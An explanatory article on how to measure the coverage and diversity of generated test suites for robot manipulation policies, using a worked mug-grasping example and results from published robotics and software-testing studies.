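# Measuring the coverage and diversity of generated robot test suites

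## Test suites, situations and failures

A robot test suite is a collection of situations in which engineers run a robot's controller to find out where it fails. Researchers used to build these situations by hand, usually in small numbers, but software can now generate them in bulk. *Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation platform on which a language model generated more than 100,000 test scenarios. Nobody can judge by eye what that many tests cover, so researchers have proposed numerical measures of how much of the space of possible situations a suite explores. These measures can disagree, and a suite can score well on some of them without containing any situation in which the robot fails.

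### Policies, rollouts and oracles

The controller under test is a *policy*, a function from observations (camera images, joint angles) to robot actions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that also take an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up the mug". *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how a VLA works. The network converts the instruction and the first camera image into tokens, then uses them to predict an action, which consists of a small movement and rotation of the gripper and a command to open or close it. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the robot finishes the task or runs out of steps. One such run in one situation is called a *rollout*.

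Most large-scale testing happens in a simulator, a program that computes how objects move and what the cameras would show. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup. A number called the seed fixes the starting scene. The simulator then advances the physics in steps of 2 to 4 milliseconds, with tens of steps per policy action, until a scripted check passes or the action budget runs out. If S of N rollouts succeed, the benchmark reports a pass rate of S/N.

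That scripted check is the *oracle*, the rule that decides whether a rollout passed or failed. For a pick-up task, Wang and colleagues require the robot to grasp the correct object and lift it at least 0.02 metres for five consecutive frames. Rules like this are short pieces of code, and they can pass a failed rollout or reject a correct one. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error a phantom success and the second a silent failure. In one of its cases, the robot had to place an object on a stand. The code checked only whether the object was within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the gripper had received the command to open, so it passed a rollout in which the robot was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm in the air.

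The simulator can produce false failures too. Zhou and colleagues recorded a rollout in which the robot set a can down inside a basket. The physics engine wrongly computed an overlap between the can and the basket wall, and the can shot out at 22 metres per second. The benchmark counted this as a failure of the policy. Such errors affect any measure based on failures, but not measures based only on the starting scenes.

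A failure also means little if no robot could have succeeded. A situation is *feasible* if it can physically occur and the task is possible in it. Random generation easily produces infeasible situations. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) gives the example of a cooking pot that ends up out of the robot's reach. Wang and colleagues keep a hand-written list of impossible pairings, such as an apple resting stably on a ball. Nobody can write such a list for dozens of parameters. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) instead runs a second, independently trained policy in the same situation and counts the failure only if that policy succeeds. This removes impossible tests, but it also discards feasible ones that defeat both policies, and those may be the ones a tester would most like to see.

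### How a generator builds a suite

The *situation space* is the set of all scenes, tasks and conditions that a suite should sample from. A *factor* is one dimension along which situations vary, such as lighting or the position of an object. Generators differ mainly in how they choose situations from this space.

The simplest test generator is a random sampler. The one in *VLATest* varies ten factors: the type, position and orientation of the target object; the type, position, orientation and number of distracting objects; the light intensity; and the position and orientation of the camera. It draws a target, places it at random, adds distractors at a minimum distance, and optionally changes the light and the camera. Wang and colleagues used it to generate 18,604 scenes for four tasks. *MESA* (2026) starts from a task skeleton, a piece of code that a programmer writes once, and fills in layouts,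 distractors, textures and camera poses. Every scene it generates contains several plausible pairs of object and destination, because with only one object on the table a policy could succeed without using the instruction.

A search algorithm uses the results of earlier rollouts to choose later ones. One version in *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) generates a batch of random scenes and runs the one farthest from every scene already run. Once it has recorded both passes and failures, it trains a small classifier to predict failure from the object's type, position and orientation. From then on, it runs the most distant scene in each new batch for which the classifier predicts a failure, or the most distant scene overall if the classifier predicts none.

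Generators based on language models start from a prompt. In *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a user supplies a theme such as "messy counter", and the model picks objects from a catalogue and lists the spatial relations between them. A solver turns the relations into positions, and the simulator lets the scene settle under gravity for 300 steps. If an object shifts by more than about 2 cm, the model receives an error message (for example, that the apple fell off the plate) and revises its plan. In a further stage, the model writes the task's code, including the conditions for success, so the generator also produces part of the oracle. *Genie Sim 3.0* goes further and uses a vision-language model to judge the rollouts from recorded images.

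### A worked example

In an invented example, a robot has to pick up a mug from a table. Five factors vary, with four values each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 situations.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Lighting | dim, normal, bright, side glare |
| Camera pose | low, standard, high, tilted |
| Mug position | left, centre, right, back edge |
| Clutter | none, light, moderate, heavy |
| Table texture | wood, cloth, stone, glossy |

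The factors are realistic. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) recommends much the same five for testing how robust a policy is.

The policy has three *failure modes*, classes of failures that testers treat as the same under a stated rule. Here, two failures count as the same if the same combination of values triggers them. The testers do not know these combinations in advance.

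| Failure mode | Trigger | What happens | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed mug | dim lighting | the gripper closes on air | 256 |
| Wrong object | low camera and heavy clutter | the robot lifts something else | 64 |
| Dropped mug | side glare, glossy table and mug at the back edge | the mug slips out of a poor grasp | 16 |

The number of situations a trigger covers depends on how many factors it leaves free. Dim lighting fixes one factor and leaves four free, so it covers 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 situations. Sixteen situations combine dim light with the low camera and heavy clutter, and one combines the triggers for the wrong object and the dropped mug. Each of these 17 situations contains two triggers but counts as one failure, so the robot fails in 256 + 64 + 16 − 16 − 1 = 319 situations and succeeds in the other 705, a pass rate of 68.8%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes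 that all 1,024 situations are feasible, the oracle makes no mistakes, and the same situation always gives the same result.

Random sampling produces dim lighting in about 1 in 4 tests, the pair in about 1 in 16 and the triple in about 1 in 64. The chance that 100 random tests all miss the triple is (63/64)^100, or about 21%.

### Why the pass rate is not enough

The robot succeeds in the situation with normal light, the standard camera, the mug in the centre, no clutter and a wooden table. A suite of a thousand tests that repeat this scene, each with the mug moved by a fraction of a millimetre, has a pass rate of 100%. The same suite under dim light has a pass rate of 0%. A suite with 688 tests of the first scene and 312 of the second has a pass rate of 68.8%, which is the correct figure for the whole space, although the suite covers only two of the 1,024 situations.

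Real generators are not this bad, but the pass rate still depends heavily on which scenes they select. Kanwal and colleagues ran GR00T-N1.6, a VLA from NVIDIA, on scenes in which it had to pick up an object. The same policy succeeded in 64.4% of randomly sampled scenes and in 34.7% of the scenes that their search selected. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a published benchmark score measures success under one fixed setup, but readers take it as evidence of general skill.

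### Coverage, diversity, failures and failure modes

People who want to report more than the pass rate tend to use one of four quantities, and they often use the terms for them interchangeably.

*Coverage* is the share of a predefined set that at least one test reaches. In the mug example, the set could be the 1,024 situations or all combinations of values for any two or three factors, as in t-way coverage. *Diversity* is how much the tests differ from one another, and measuring it requires no predefined set. For the mug, a natural score is the average number of factors on which two tests differ, from 0 to 5. For free text or images, researchers usually compare embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network assigns to each item. The number of failures is how many rollouts the oracle rejected. The number of failure modes is how many classes those failures fall into, which depends on the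 rule for telling the classes apart.

Four small suites for the mug task show how far these can separate.

| Suite | Tests | Coverage of situations | Diversity (0 to 5) | Failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of one scene in dim light | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Every situation without dim light, low camera or glossy table | 432 | 42.2% | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Three tests that differ on all factors, with no trigger among them | 3 | 0.3% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
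| Three tests that differ on all factors, with one trigger each | 3 | 0.3% | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The suite of 432 tests reaches more than two fifths of the space but finds no failures, because it omits one value of each of three factors and the failures happen to depend on those values. The two suites of three tests have the same coverage and diversity scores, but one finds no failures and the other finds all of the policy's failure modes. No formula based only on those two scores could distinguish these suites. Finding out whether coverage and diversity help on average would require empirical evidence from many suites and policies, which this example does not provide.

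The thousand near-copies illustrate a problem that testers meet in practice. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) notes that two failing scenes may differ only in the slight rotation of a piece of luggage, so it evaluates the diversity of failures separately from their number. *DreamTest* (2026) groups the recordings of failed runs by similarity and counts the groups, so that small variations of one failure do not count as new failures. Kanwal and colleagues explain that finding the same weakness again in a nearly identical scene has little diagnostic value.

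The raw number of failures is still useful when a sampler draws situations uniformly at random, because the share that fails then estimates how much of the space is dangerous. In the mug example, that share would settle near 31%. If a search steers towards failures instead, the share mostly reflects how good the search is.

### Inputs, behaviour and failures

Each of these four quantities can also be measured on inputs, behaviour or failures. Software testers have long faced a similar choice. *A Survey of the Metrics, Uses, and Subjects of Diversity-Based Techniques* (Elgendy, Hierons and McMinn, 2023) reviews 144 papers in which researchers compared tests by their inputs, their outputs, the parts of the program they executed or the requirements they exercised. For a robot, the input is everything that exists before the run, namely the factor values, the instruction and the starting image.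 Behaviour is what the policy does with that input, such as the gripper's path or the neural network's internal activity. Failures are the rollouts that the oracle rejects.

The difference between two tests' inputs can be a poor guide to the difference in the robot's behaviour. Replacing the wooden table with a cloth one changes how the mug scene looks, but the arm may follow exactly the same path. Going from moderate to heavy clutter under the low camera changes one factor by one step, yet the robot reaches for the wrong object. *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measures inputs and behaviour separately for tasks that language models write. One score compares the task descriptions, and another is based on the robot's recorded movements, because tasks with quite different descriptions can involve very similar motion.

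Input measures save time because they can be computed before any test is run. Wang and colleagues report about 20 seconds for an average simulated task, and their 78,604 runs took more than 580 hours of GPU time. At 20 seconds per task, one machine could try all 1,024 mug situations in under six hours. Ten factors with ten values each would give ten billion situations, which would take the same machine more than 6,000 years. A tester would have to choose a small fraction of them before running anything, when only the inputs are available.

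Measures of the robot's behaviour require rollouts, and failure measures also require an oracle. The two kinds of measure can overlap. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) defines a failure as a violation of the task specification and groups the recorded trajectories of failing runs. It uses these groups both to score behavioural diversity and to count distinct failures. Failure measures come closest to what a tester wants to know, but they cover only failures the suite has already found. The 432 mug tests produce a failure count of zero, the same count a flawless policy would produce.

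## Coverage of positions and situations

The simplest way to measure coverage against a predefined set is to divide the situation space into K cells. If the tests reach V of them, coverage is V/K. The mug example has four cells if the tester looks only at the mug's position, and 1,024 if each situation is its own cell. Cells can also divide a more abstract space than a table, as in archives of policy embeddings. A second test in the same cell doesn't raise coverage, however much its situation differs from the first.

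### Situation coverage

Coverage is an idea from software testing, where engineers often measure the share of a program's lines that at least one test executes. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, argued that this is not enough for an autonomous robot. Suppose a delivery robot's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Tests in all three conditions can execute all of the weather code without revealing that the robot has no plan for snow, because no code for snow exists. The 2015 paper proposed measuring situation coverage instead, based on the external situations the robot meets. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, give the example of a self-driving car that must meet each of four kinds of road user at each of 15 junction shapes, which makes 60 combinations.

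Alexander and colleagues describe two versions of situation coverage. Macro coverage measures the input, meaning what the scene contains, so a parked car on the map is enough to cover "parked car". Micro coverage measures behaviour during the run, so the robot has to come up behind the parked car and overtake it.

Both versions assume that the robot behaves the same way, or at least fails the same way, throughout a cell (the *uniformity hypothesis*). Alexander and colleagues think a coverage criterion has little value without some reason to believe this, such as experience of what has caused trouble for similar robots. They also warn that a generator can satisfy a criterion with easy tests that each cover one item and barely challenge the robot. For both reasons, they recommend situation coverage only alongside other criteria. Researchers at York have since extended the approach to other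 machines. *SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander, 2021) applies it to robots that work beside people, and *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) applies it to a drone in a mine.

Engineers who test automated cars use a similar measure for databases of recorded traffic. In de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, a cell is a pair made up of a scenario category (such as another car cutting in) and a tag (such as a truck nearby). The formula can require more than one example per cell:

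Coverage(n) = [sum over all pairs of min(n, N)] / (n × number of pairs)

Here N is the number of recorded scenarios that match the pair, and n is the number required. The measure was applied to more than 200,000 scenarios from German motorways, with 10 categories and 18 tags, which make 180 pairs. The rarest pair had 12 scenarios, so coverage is 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, that pair contributes 0.12 instead of 1, and total coverage is about 97%.

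### Experiments with seeded faults

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, studied whether filling more cells helps to find faults. They used *seeded defects*, which are faults put into the software on purpose. Their simulated car had to find a target on a small road network without hitting anything. They defined the cells by three distances: from the start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. Each distance had six levels, which gives 216 cells.

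One generator produced 20,000 random maps and ran only those that fell into an empty cell. It filled about 170 cells, or 80%. The other generator ran every random map it produced. In the same amount of computing time, it ran 218 maps and filled about 78 cells, or 36%.

Despite this gap, both generators revealed all seven seeded faults. On average, a map revealed 5.05 faults with the coverage-guided generator and 4.50 with the random one. In another set of suites with coverage between 38% and 68%, coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

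This is weak evidence against situation coverage, because the faults were easy to find. A fifth of the random maps revealed all seven. The car also had accidents in about a third of the runs with no seeded fault, so some apparent detections were probably false.

Proma and Alexander therefore tried subtler faults in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. An earlier experiment had raised the vision system's confidence threshold for recognising another car from 0.70 to 0.95, but Proma and Alexander raised it only to 0.80. They expected coverage guidance to do better than random generation on such faults, but random generation again revealed more failures.

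Coverage can fall as tests become more useful. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) simulated pedestrians who stepped into the path of a car. A test ended as soon as a pedestrian created a danger that the car could still avoid. When there were few pedestrians, those with better decision-making created more of these dangers but covered fewer situations because their tests ended sooner.

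### Trajectory coverage

The best-known coverage measure for VLAs also comes from driving. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) divides a stretch of simulated road into 1 m × 1 m blocks and defines *trajectory coverage* as the set of blocks that the car drives through. The generator moves the surrounding vehicles, and when a test takes the car into a new block, the generator keeps that test as a starting point for further variations.

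In 40 runs, this method found two collisions and a near-collision, while random placement found none. In one of the collisions, the car crossed a double yellow line to get around stopped vehicles and hit a traffic cone, because the software had not checked the type of line. Forty runs on one stretch of road are not much evidence, but the measure at least depended on the car's behavior.

In *VLATest*, Wang and colleagues adopted the name "trajectory coverage" for a different measure, the share of positions on the desk at which at least one test places a target object. This turns a micro measure into a macro one. Because the score depends only on where the tests place objects, a robot that never moved would get the same score as one that completed every task.

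They computed the measure for each of their four tasks. Coverage rose from about 0.09 with 10 tests to 1.00 with 1,000, and they concluded that the generated scenes were sufficient. They acknowledged that the measure might not be the best one, but called it a pragmatic choice because no established measure existed for robot manipulation.

### What random placement would cover

To interpret these figures, it helps to know what blind placement would achieve. Suppose each test puts the object in one of K cells at random, with the same chance for every cell. One test misses a given cell with probability 1 − 1/K, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^n. The expected coverage is therefore

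1 − (1 − 1/K)^n

For comparison, the last column of the table applies this formula to a grid of 100 cells. These values are not results from *VLATest*.

| Tests | Coverage that Wang and colleagues report | Expected from random placement, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 to 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.62 to 0.66 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The paper does not state how many cells the desk was divided into, so the figure of 100 is an inference. If each test contributes one position, the results for 100 tests imply between 93 and 104 cells, and a 10 × 10 grid would be a natural choice. With 100 tests in 100 cells, chance typically moves the result by about 0.03 in either direction, which is enough to explain the differences between the four tasks.

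The match is unsurprising, since the generator placed objects at random, but it means the coverage figures reflect little more than the number of tests per cell. For large K, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−n/K), so an average of one random test per cell gives about 63% coverage, two give 86% and three give 95%. With 1,000 tests and 100 cells, practically any uniform sampler reaches 100%, whatever else is in the scenes.

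Coverage above this baseline means the generator spreads its tests more evenly than chance would, and coverage below it means the tests cluster. In the study by Hawkins and Alexander, 218 maps placed uniformly at random over 216 cells would have covered about 64% of them, but the random generator covered only 36%. Its maps tended to be small, so long distances between the car and its target were rare.

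### Coverage among failing runs

Kanwal and colleagues also use trajectory coverage, and add two measures that count only failures. Trajectory coverage under failure is the share of cells that failing tests reach. Failed-object coverage is the share of objects with which the policy fails at least once. They ran each generator ten times on each of four policies, with 200 tests per run, seven objects and a placement area of about 45 cm × 40 cm.

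The results for GR00T-N1.6 are the most instructive. The table compares random scenes with their distance-based search, with and without failure prediction.

| Generator | Failure rate | Trajectory coverage | Trajectory coverage under failure | Failed-object coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.6% | about 86% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Distance only | 36.5% | about 86% | 79.9% | 95.8% |
| Distance and failure prediction | 65.3% | about 86% | 83.0% | 84.8% |

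The number of failures nearly doubled, from about 71 to about 131 out of 200, while trajectory coverage stayed the same. Failed-object coverage fell from about 6.7 of the seven objects to about 5.9, because the search concentrated on objects predicted to cause failures. A variant that weighed the predicted chance of failure against distance avoided this trade-off, with a failure rate of 62.8% and a failed-object coverage of 97.1%.

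The rise in trajectory coverage under failure, from 78.2% to 83.0%, is harder to interpret, because more failures will usually cover more cells. On a grid of 100 cells, 71 failures in random positions would cover about 51% of the cells and 131 would cover about 73%, even if the failures were no more varied. It would be fairer to draw the same number of failures from each suite and compare their coverage.

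The paper also leaves unclear what the cells are. It defines trajectory coverage by object positions, but defines the version for failures by "trajectory bins". If each run counted as one position on a 100-cell grid, 71 failures could cover at most 71% of it, not 78.2%. Trajectory coverage under random testing varied by policy, from 66.8% for OpenVLA to about 86% for GR00T-N1.6, though random placement of objects should not depend on the policy. There may be fewer than 100 cells, the robot's movements may affect the count, or the set-ups may differ in some other way.

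Kanwal and colleagues describe trajectory coverage under failure as an estimate of the diversity of the behaviour behind failures. This overstates what the metric measures if the cells are object positions. In the mug example, four tests in dim light, one for each mug position, give 100% coverage under failure, but all four fail in the same way, with the gripper closing on air. Three tests with the mug at the back edge, each with a different trigger, give only 25% coverage but reveal all three failure modes.

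Position coverage shows where failures occur, which can help explain them. If they all lie near one edge of the desk, for example, the arm may have trouble reaching that far. The original driving version comes closer to measuring behaviour because it follows the vehicle's path, but a car that brakes smoothly and one that brakes too late can pass through the same blocks.

### Cell size

A suite's coverage can change with how the tester draws the cells, even if the tests stay the same. The table shows the expected coverage of 200 random object positions in a 45 cm × 40 cm area.

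| Cell size | Number of cells | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm × 5 cm | 72 | 94% |
| 2.5 cm × 2.5 cm | 288 | 50% |
| 1 cm × 1 cm | 1,800 | 11% |

Anyone who picks the cell size after seeing the results can therefore report almost any figure. The published studies give little guidance on the right size. Hawkins and Alexander call their six levels arbitrary, and Hu and colleagues chose 1 m blocks for simplicity and left the question to future work. It would be better to base the size on the distance over which the robot's behaviour changes. If a gripper tolerates an error of 1 cm, a cell of 5 cm is probably too coarse. Whatever the size, readers can work out the random baseline if the report gives the number of cells and the number of tests.

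Broad categories have the same effect as large cells. De Gelder and colleagues also found that about 75% of the moments in their recordings belonged to at least one scenario category. Adding a category for "no vehicle ahead" would have raised this to 100%. They point out that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give full coverage while missing important details, such as the path of a nearby car.

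### Infeasible cells

Some cells may be impossible to reach. Hu and colleagues used a rectangle of about 124 m × 62 m, or roughly 7,700 blocks, and note that the car may be unable to reach some of them. In the mug example, suppose heavy clutter leaves no room for the mug at the back edge. That rules out 64 of the 1,024 situations, so even a perfect suite would reach only 93.75% of them. De Gelder and colleagues give an example from traffic, where a car is far less likely to cut in on a single-lane road.

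One remedy is to remove infeasible cells from the denominator, but someone has to decide which cells are infeasible. Labelling an untested cell infeasible raises coverage without any new tests and may hide a failure.

Even after 20,000 maps, the coverage-guided generator of Hawkins and Alexander left about 46 of the 216 cells empty. If all the cells had been equally likely, each would have received about 93 maps, so the empty ones must have been very rare or impossible. The counts alone cannot show which. A tester can show this uncertainty by listing empty cells separately as infeasible, feasible but untested, or unknown.

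### Different outcomes in one cell

Coverage is also misleading when the uniformity hypothesis is false. Suppose the robot fails in one tenth of the situations in a cell. A single random test fills the cell but has a 10% chance of finding the failure. Ten random tests have a 65% chance, but they score no better under the simple measure. The formula with a minimum of n examples helps because a cell with one of ten required tests counts as only a tenth covered.

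Cells defined only by object position are especially likely to mix outcomes. In *VLATest*, two scenes with the target in the same place could differ in the type of object, its orientation and the distractors around it. Wang and colleagues found that the average success rate for picking up an object fell from 17.3% with no distractors to 8.3% with four, so position alone does not decide the outcome. When a suite has several tests per cell, a tester can check for mixed outcomes by counting the cells that contain both successes and failures. If there are many, the cells are too large or leave out a factor that matters.

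### Missing dimensions

A suite can cover every cell and still miss a whole class of failures if the cells leave out a factor. Wang and colleagues reached 100% coverage with 1,000 scenes per task, all using the default lighting and camera pose. They then repeated each of the 1,434 successful runs three times under different lighting, and on average only 61.3% still succeeded. When they instead rotated the camera by up to 5° and moved it by up to 5 cm, only 34.0% did. The objects stayed where they were, so trajectory coverage could not reflect any of these changes.

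Adding the missing factors to the grid makes such gaps visible, but it multiplies the number of cells. A grid with 100 object positions, four lighting levels and four camera poses has 1,600 cells, and 1,000 random tests would cover about 46% of them. Adding four levels of clutter would increase the number of cells to 6,400, of which 1,000 random tests would cover about 14%.

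## Coverage of factor combinations

Software testers have long faced grids that are too large to fill, and many require only that every combination of values of any two or three factors appear in at least one test, whatever values the other factors take. In the grid with 6,400 cells, 1,000 random tests reach about 14% of the cells but contain about 92% of the 1,248 possible pairs of values.

This measure is *t-way coverage*, where t is the number of factors in each combination. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

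t-way coverage = (feasible t-way combinations that appear in at least one test) / (all feasible t-way combinations)

A suite that scores 100% is a *covering array* of strength t. When t = 1, the suite only has to include each value of each factor once. When t equals the number of factors, the measure is the share of all possible situations that the suite includes.

### Pairs and triples in the mug example

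The mug task has five factors with four values each. There are 10 ways to choose two factors, and each choice gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 160 pairs. There are also 10 ways to choose three factors, and each gives 64 triples, so there are 640 triples. One test contains 10 pairs and 10 triples.

Any two factors have 16 pairs of values, and each test covers only one of them. A suite therefore needs at least 16 tests to cover every pair, and 16 well-chosen tests are enough. Each cell in the body of this table is one test, which combines a mug position, a clutter setting and a table texture.

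| Lighting | Low camera | Standard camera | High camera | Tilted camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | left, none, glossy | centre, moderate, wood | right, heavy, cloth | back edge, light, stone |
| Normal | centre, light, cloth | left, heavy, stone | back edge, moderate, glossy | right, none, wood |
| Bright | right, moderate, stone | back edge, none, cloth | left, light, wood | centre, heavy, glossy |
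| Side glare | back edge, heavy, wood | right, light, glossy | centre, none, stone | left, moderate, cloth |

Every pair appears exactly once. Heavy clutter and a glossy table, for instance, occur together only under bright light with the tilted camera.

The robot fails five of the 16 tests. Four have dim light, and the fifth combines the low camera with heavy clutter. The failure rate of 31.25% is almost exactly the true rate of 31.15%, but the suite misses the dropped mug. The only test with side glare and a glossy table has the mug on the right, and the only test with side glare and the mug at the back edge has a wooden table. If the tester assigned the values to the rows and columns at random, the suite would have a 25% chance of including the triple of side glare, glossy table and back edge, because it contains 16 of the 64 triples for those three factors.

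The next table compares this suite with 16 random tests. The random figures are expected values from the formula 1 − (1 − 1/4^t)^16.

| t | Combinations | Covering array of 16 tests | 16 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | 160 | 100% | 64% |
| 3 | 640 | 25% | 22% |
| 4 | 1,280 | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Nearly all of the covering array's advantage over random tests is in covering pairs. It is certain to include the low camera with heavy clutter, while 16 random tests have a 64% chance of including that pair. The two kinds of suite are almost equally likely to miss the triple that makes the robot drop the mug.

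The formula does not depend on the number of factors. Sixteen random tests of a scene with 20 four-valued factors would still cover about 64% of the pairs, but only a tiny share of the possible situations. This makes t-way coverage practical for large spaces, but a high score for pairs does not necessarily mean that a suite covers much of the space.

A suite of 64 tests can cover every triple in the mug example, so it would include all three triggers. In general, a covering array is certain to include a trigger only if t is at least the number of factors in the trigger, a number the tester does not know in advance.

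Including a trigger does not guarantee that the tester will recognise its effect. Suppose the only test with the low camera and heavy clutter also had dim light. The gripper might close on air, and the tester would attribute the failure to the light.

### Constraints between factors

Some combinations cannot occur, and the formula excludes them from both counts. Qin and colleagues give the example of a program that runs on three operating systems, with three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which makes 36 configurations. A rule that forbids one combination of system, browser and network removes two of them, one for each database. Nine tests are enough to cover every feasible pair of values in the remaining 34.

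Constraints can also make a covering array incomplete. Suppose again that heavy clutter leaves no room for the mug at the back edge. This makes only one of the 160 pairs infeasible, but the array above includes that pair in a test under side glare. That test is also the only one that combines the low camera with heavy clutter. If the tester deletes it, the remaining 15 tests cover 150 of the 159 feasible pairs, or 94%, and the suite no longer finds the wrong-object failure.

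Two new tests restore the lost coverage. Both keep the side glare, the low camera and the wooden table. One leaves the mug at the back edge and removes the clutter, and the other keeps the heavy clutter and moves the mug to the centre. The resulting 17 tests cover all 159 feasible pairs.

### Continuous factors

Lighting and camera pose vary continuously, so a tester has to divide their ranges into bins before counting combinations. With b bins per factor, a suite needs at least b² tests to cover every pair and b³ to cover every triple. Going from four bins to eight raises the minimum from 16 to 64 tests for pairs and from 64 to 512 for triples.

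Wide bins keep the suite small, but like large cells, they can count as covered even when the tests miss a failure inside them. A miss becomes more likely with each additional factor the failure depends on. Suppose a failure occurs only in one fifth of a lighting bin and one fifth of a position bin. A random test in that pair of bins has a 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%, chance of triggering it. If the failure also needs one fifth of a camera bin, the chance drops to 0.8%.

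How far each factor varies also matters. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) let a simulated camera move by up to 2.5, 5 or 7.5 cm along each axis. The drop in the policies' success roughly doubled as the range widened. A suite with four bins inside the narrowest range could reach 100% pair coverage, and so could one with four bins inside the widest, so the coverage figure means little unless the ranges are given with it.

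### Where the factors come from

The choice of factors determines which combinations exist. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic list of factors called STAR-Gen. It starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and classifies changes to the task by what they affect. A change is visual if it alters the first camera images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move the robot differently. Asking for "the orange object" instead of "the carrot" is purely semantic. Moving the carrot is visual and behavioural, and replacing it with a zucchini is all three.

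These labels combine into seven categories, which Gao and colleagues divide into 22 axes, each containing one or more factors. The five factors in the mug example belong to only two of the seven categories. Lighting, camera pose and table texture are visual, while mug position and clutter are visual and behavioural. None changes the instruction, so a suite could cover every pair, or even all 1,024 situations, without revealing that the robot ignores the word "mug".

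Policies do fail in this way. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the object named in the instruction to another object in the same scene. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used open VLA, fell almost to zero. When told to pick up the butter, for example, the robot still picked up the alphabet soup from the original task.

Gao and colleagues also built a real-robot benchmark from their taxonomy. Its 55 variations cover 13 of the 22 axes, a one-way coverage of 59% if each axis counts as one item. The benchmark makes one change at a time by design, so the taxonomy provides axes to combine but does not show which combinations to test. Gao and colleagues argue that the seven categories are complete for policies with these inputs and outputs, but they derived the 22 axes from existing research and expect others to add more axes.

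Language models make it harder to keep the list fixed, because a generator like the one in *RoboLab* can produce objects and arrangements that nobody listed beforehand. To compute t-way coverage, someone must label every scene with values of the chosen factors, and anything those factors don't describe doesn't count toward the score.

Adding a factor changes the scores of old suites. Suppose a language model generates scenes in which the mug holds water, coffee or pens, and the tester adds the mug's contents as a sixth factor with four values (empty, water, coffee and pens). This creates 80 new pairs. If the mug was always empty in the original 16 tests, those tests cover only 20 of the new pairs, and their pair coverage falls from 100% to 75%. To compare two generators fairly, testers therefore need to fix the list of factors and values in advance and count the scenes that contain something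 outside it.

T-way coverage is still useful for such scenes because it can expose biases in the generator. If a language model tends to make dim rooms untidy, even a thousand scenes may contain no dim room with a clear table. Pair coverage would show this gap, which coverage of single values would miss.

### Evidence from ordinary software

The case for testing small combinations of factors comes from software. Qin and colleagues cite earlier analyses of fault reports in which two-way testing could detect more than 70% of faults and three-way testing about 90%.

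In their own experiments, they compared t-way coverage with other measures on eight open-source programs, including the search tool grep and the Linux kernel. They generated more than 270,000 suites of 2 to 50 tests, some at random and some with an algorithm that spreads the tests apart. For each measure they calculated R², the share of variation in fault detection that a linear fit to the measure explains.

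| Measure | Mean R², random suites | Mean R², spread-out suites |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way coverage | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Average distance to the nearest other test | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Average distance between all pairs of tests | 0.03 | 0.47 |

Distance here is the share of factors on which two tests differ, so the last row is a rescaled version of the diversity score for the mug example. Among random suites, this distance predicted almost nothing. A weighted sum of coverage at several strengths had a mean R² of 0.60, marginally higher than three-way coverage, but Qin and colleagues ranked plain t-way coverage first overall.

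Three-factor combinations (t = 3) worked best because coverage of single values and pairs soon approaches 100% and stops distinguishing between suites, while there are so many combinations of four or more factors that every small suite covers close to none of them. Someone testing a robot could choose t in the same way. For 16 mug tests, a covering array and a random suite differ in pair coverage but barely differ in four-way coverage.

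The figure of 0.59 probably overstates how much coverage itself contributes. The analysis pools suites of different sizes, and larger suites both contain more combinations and find more faults. The average distance between random tests hardly depends on the number of tests, so suite size does not inflate its result in the same way. In three of the programs, including the Linux kernel, the faults are also defined as particular combinations of values, which favours any measure that counts combinations. R² ranges from about 0.04 in one version of the gzip experiment to 0.95 in one version of the grep experiment.

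It is also unclear whether the pattern carries over to robots. Faults in conventional programs are often on branches that depend on a few settings, but a VLA processes the whole image at once, and there is no obvious reason for its failures to depend on only two or three factors.

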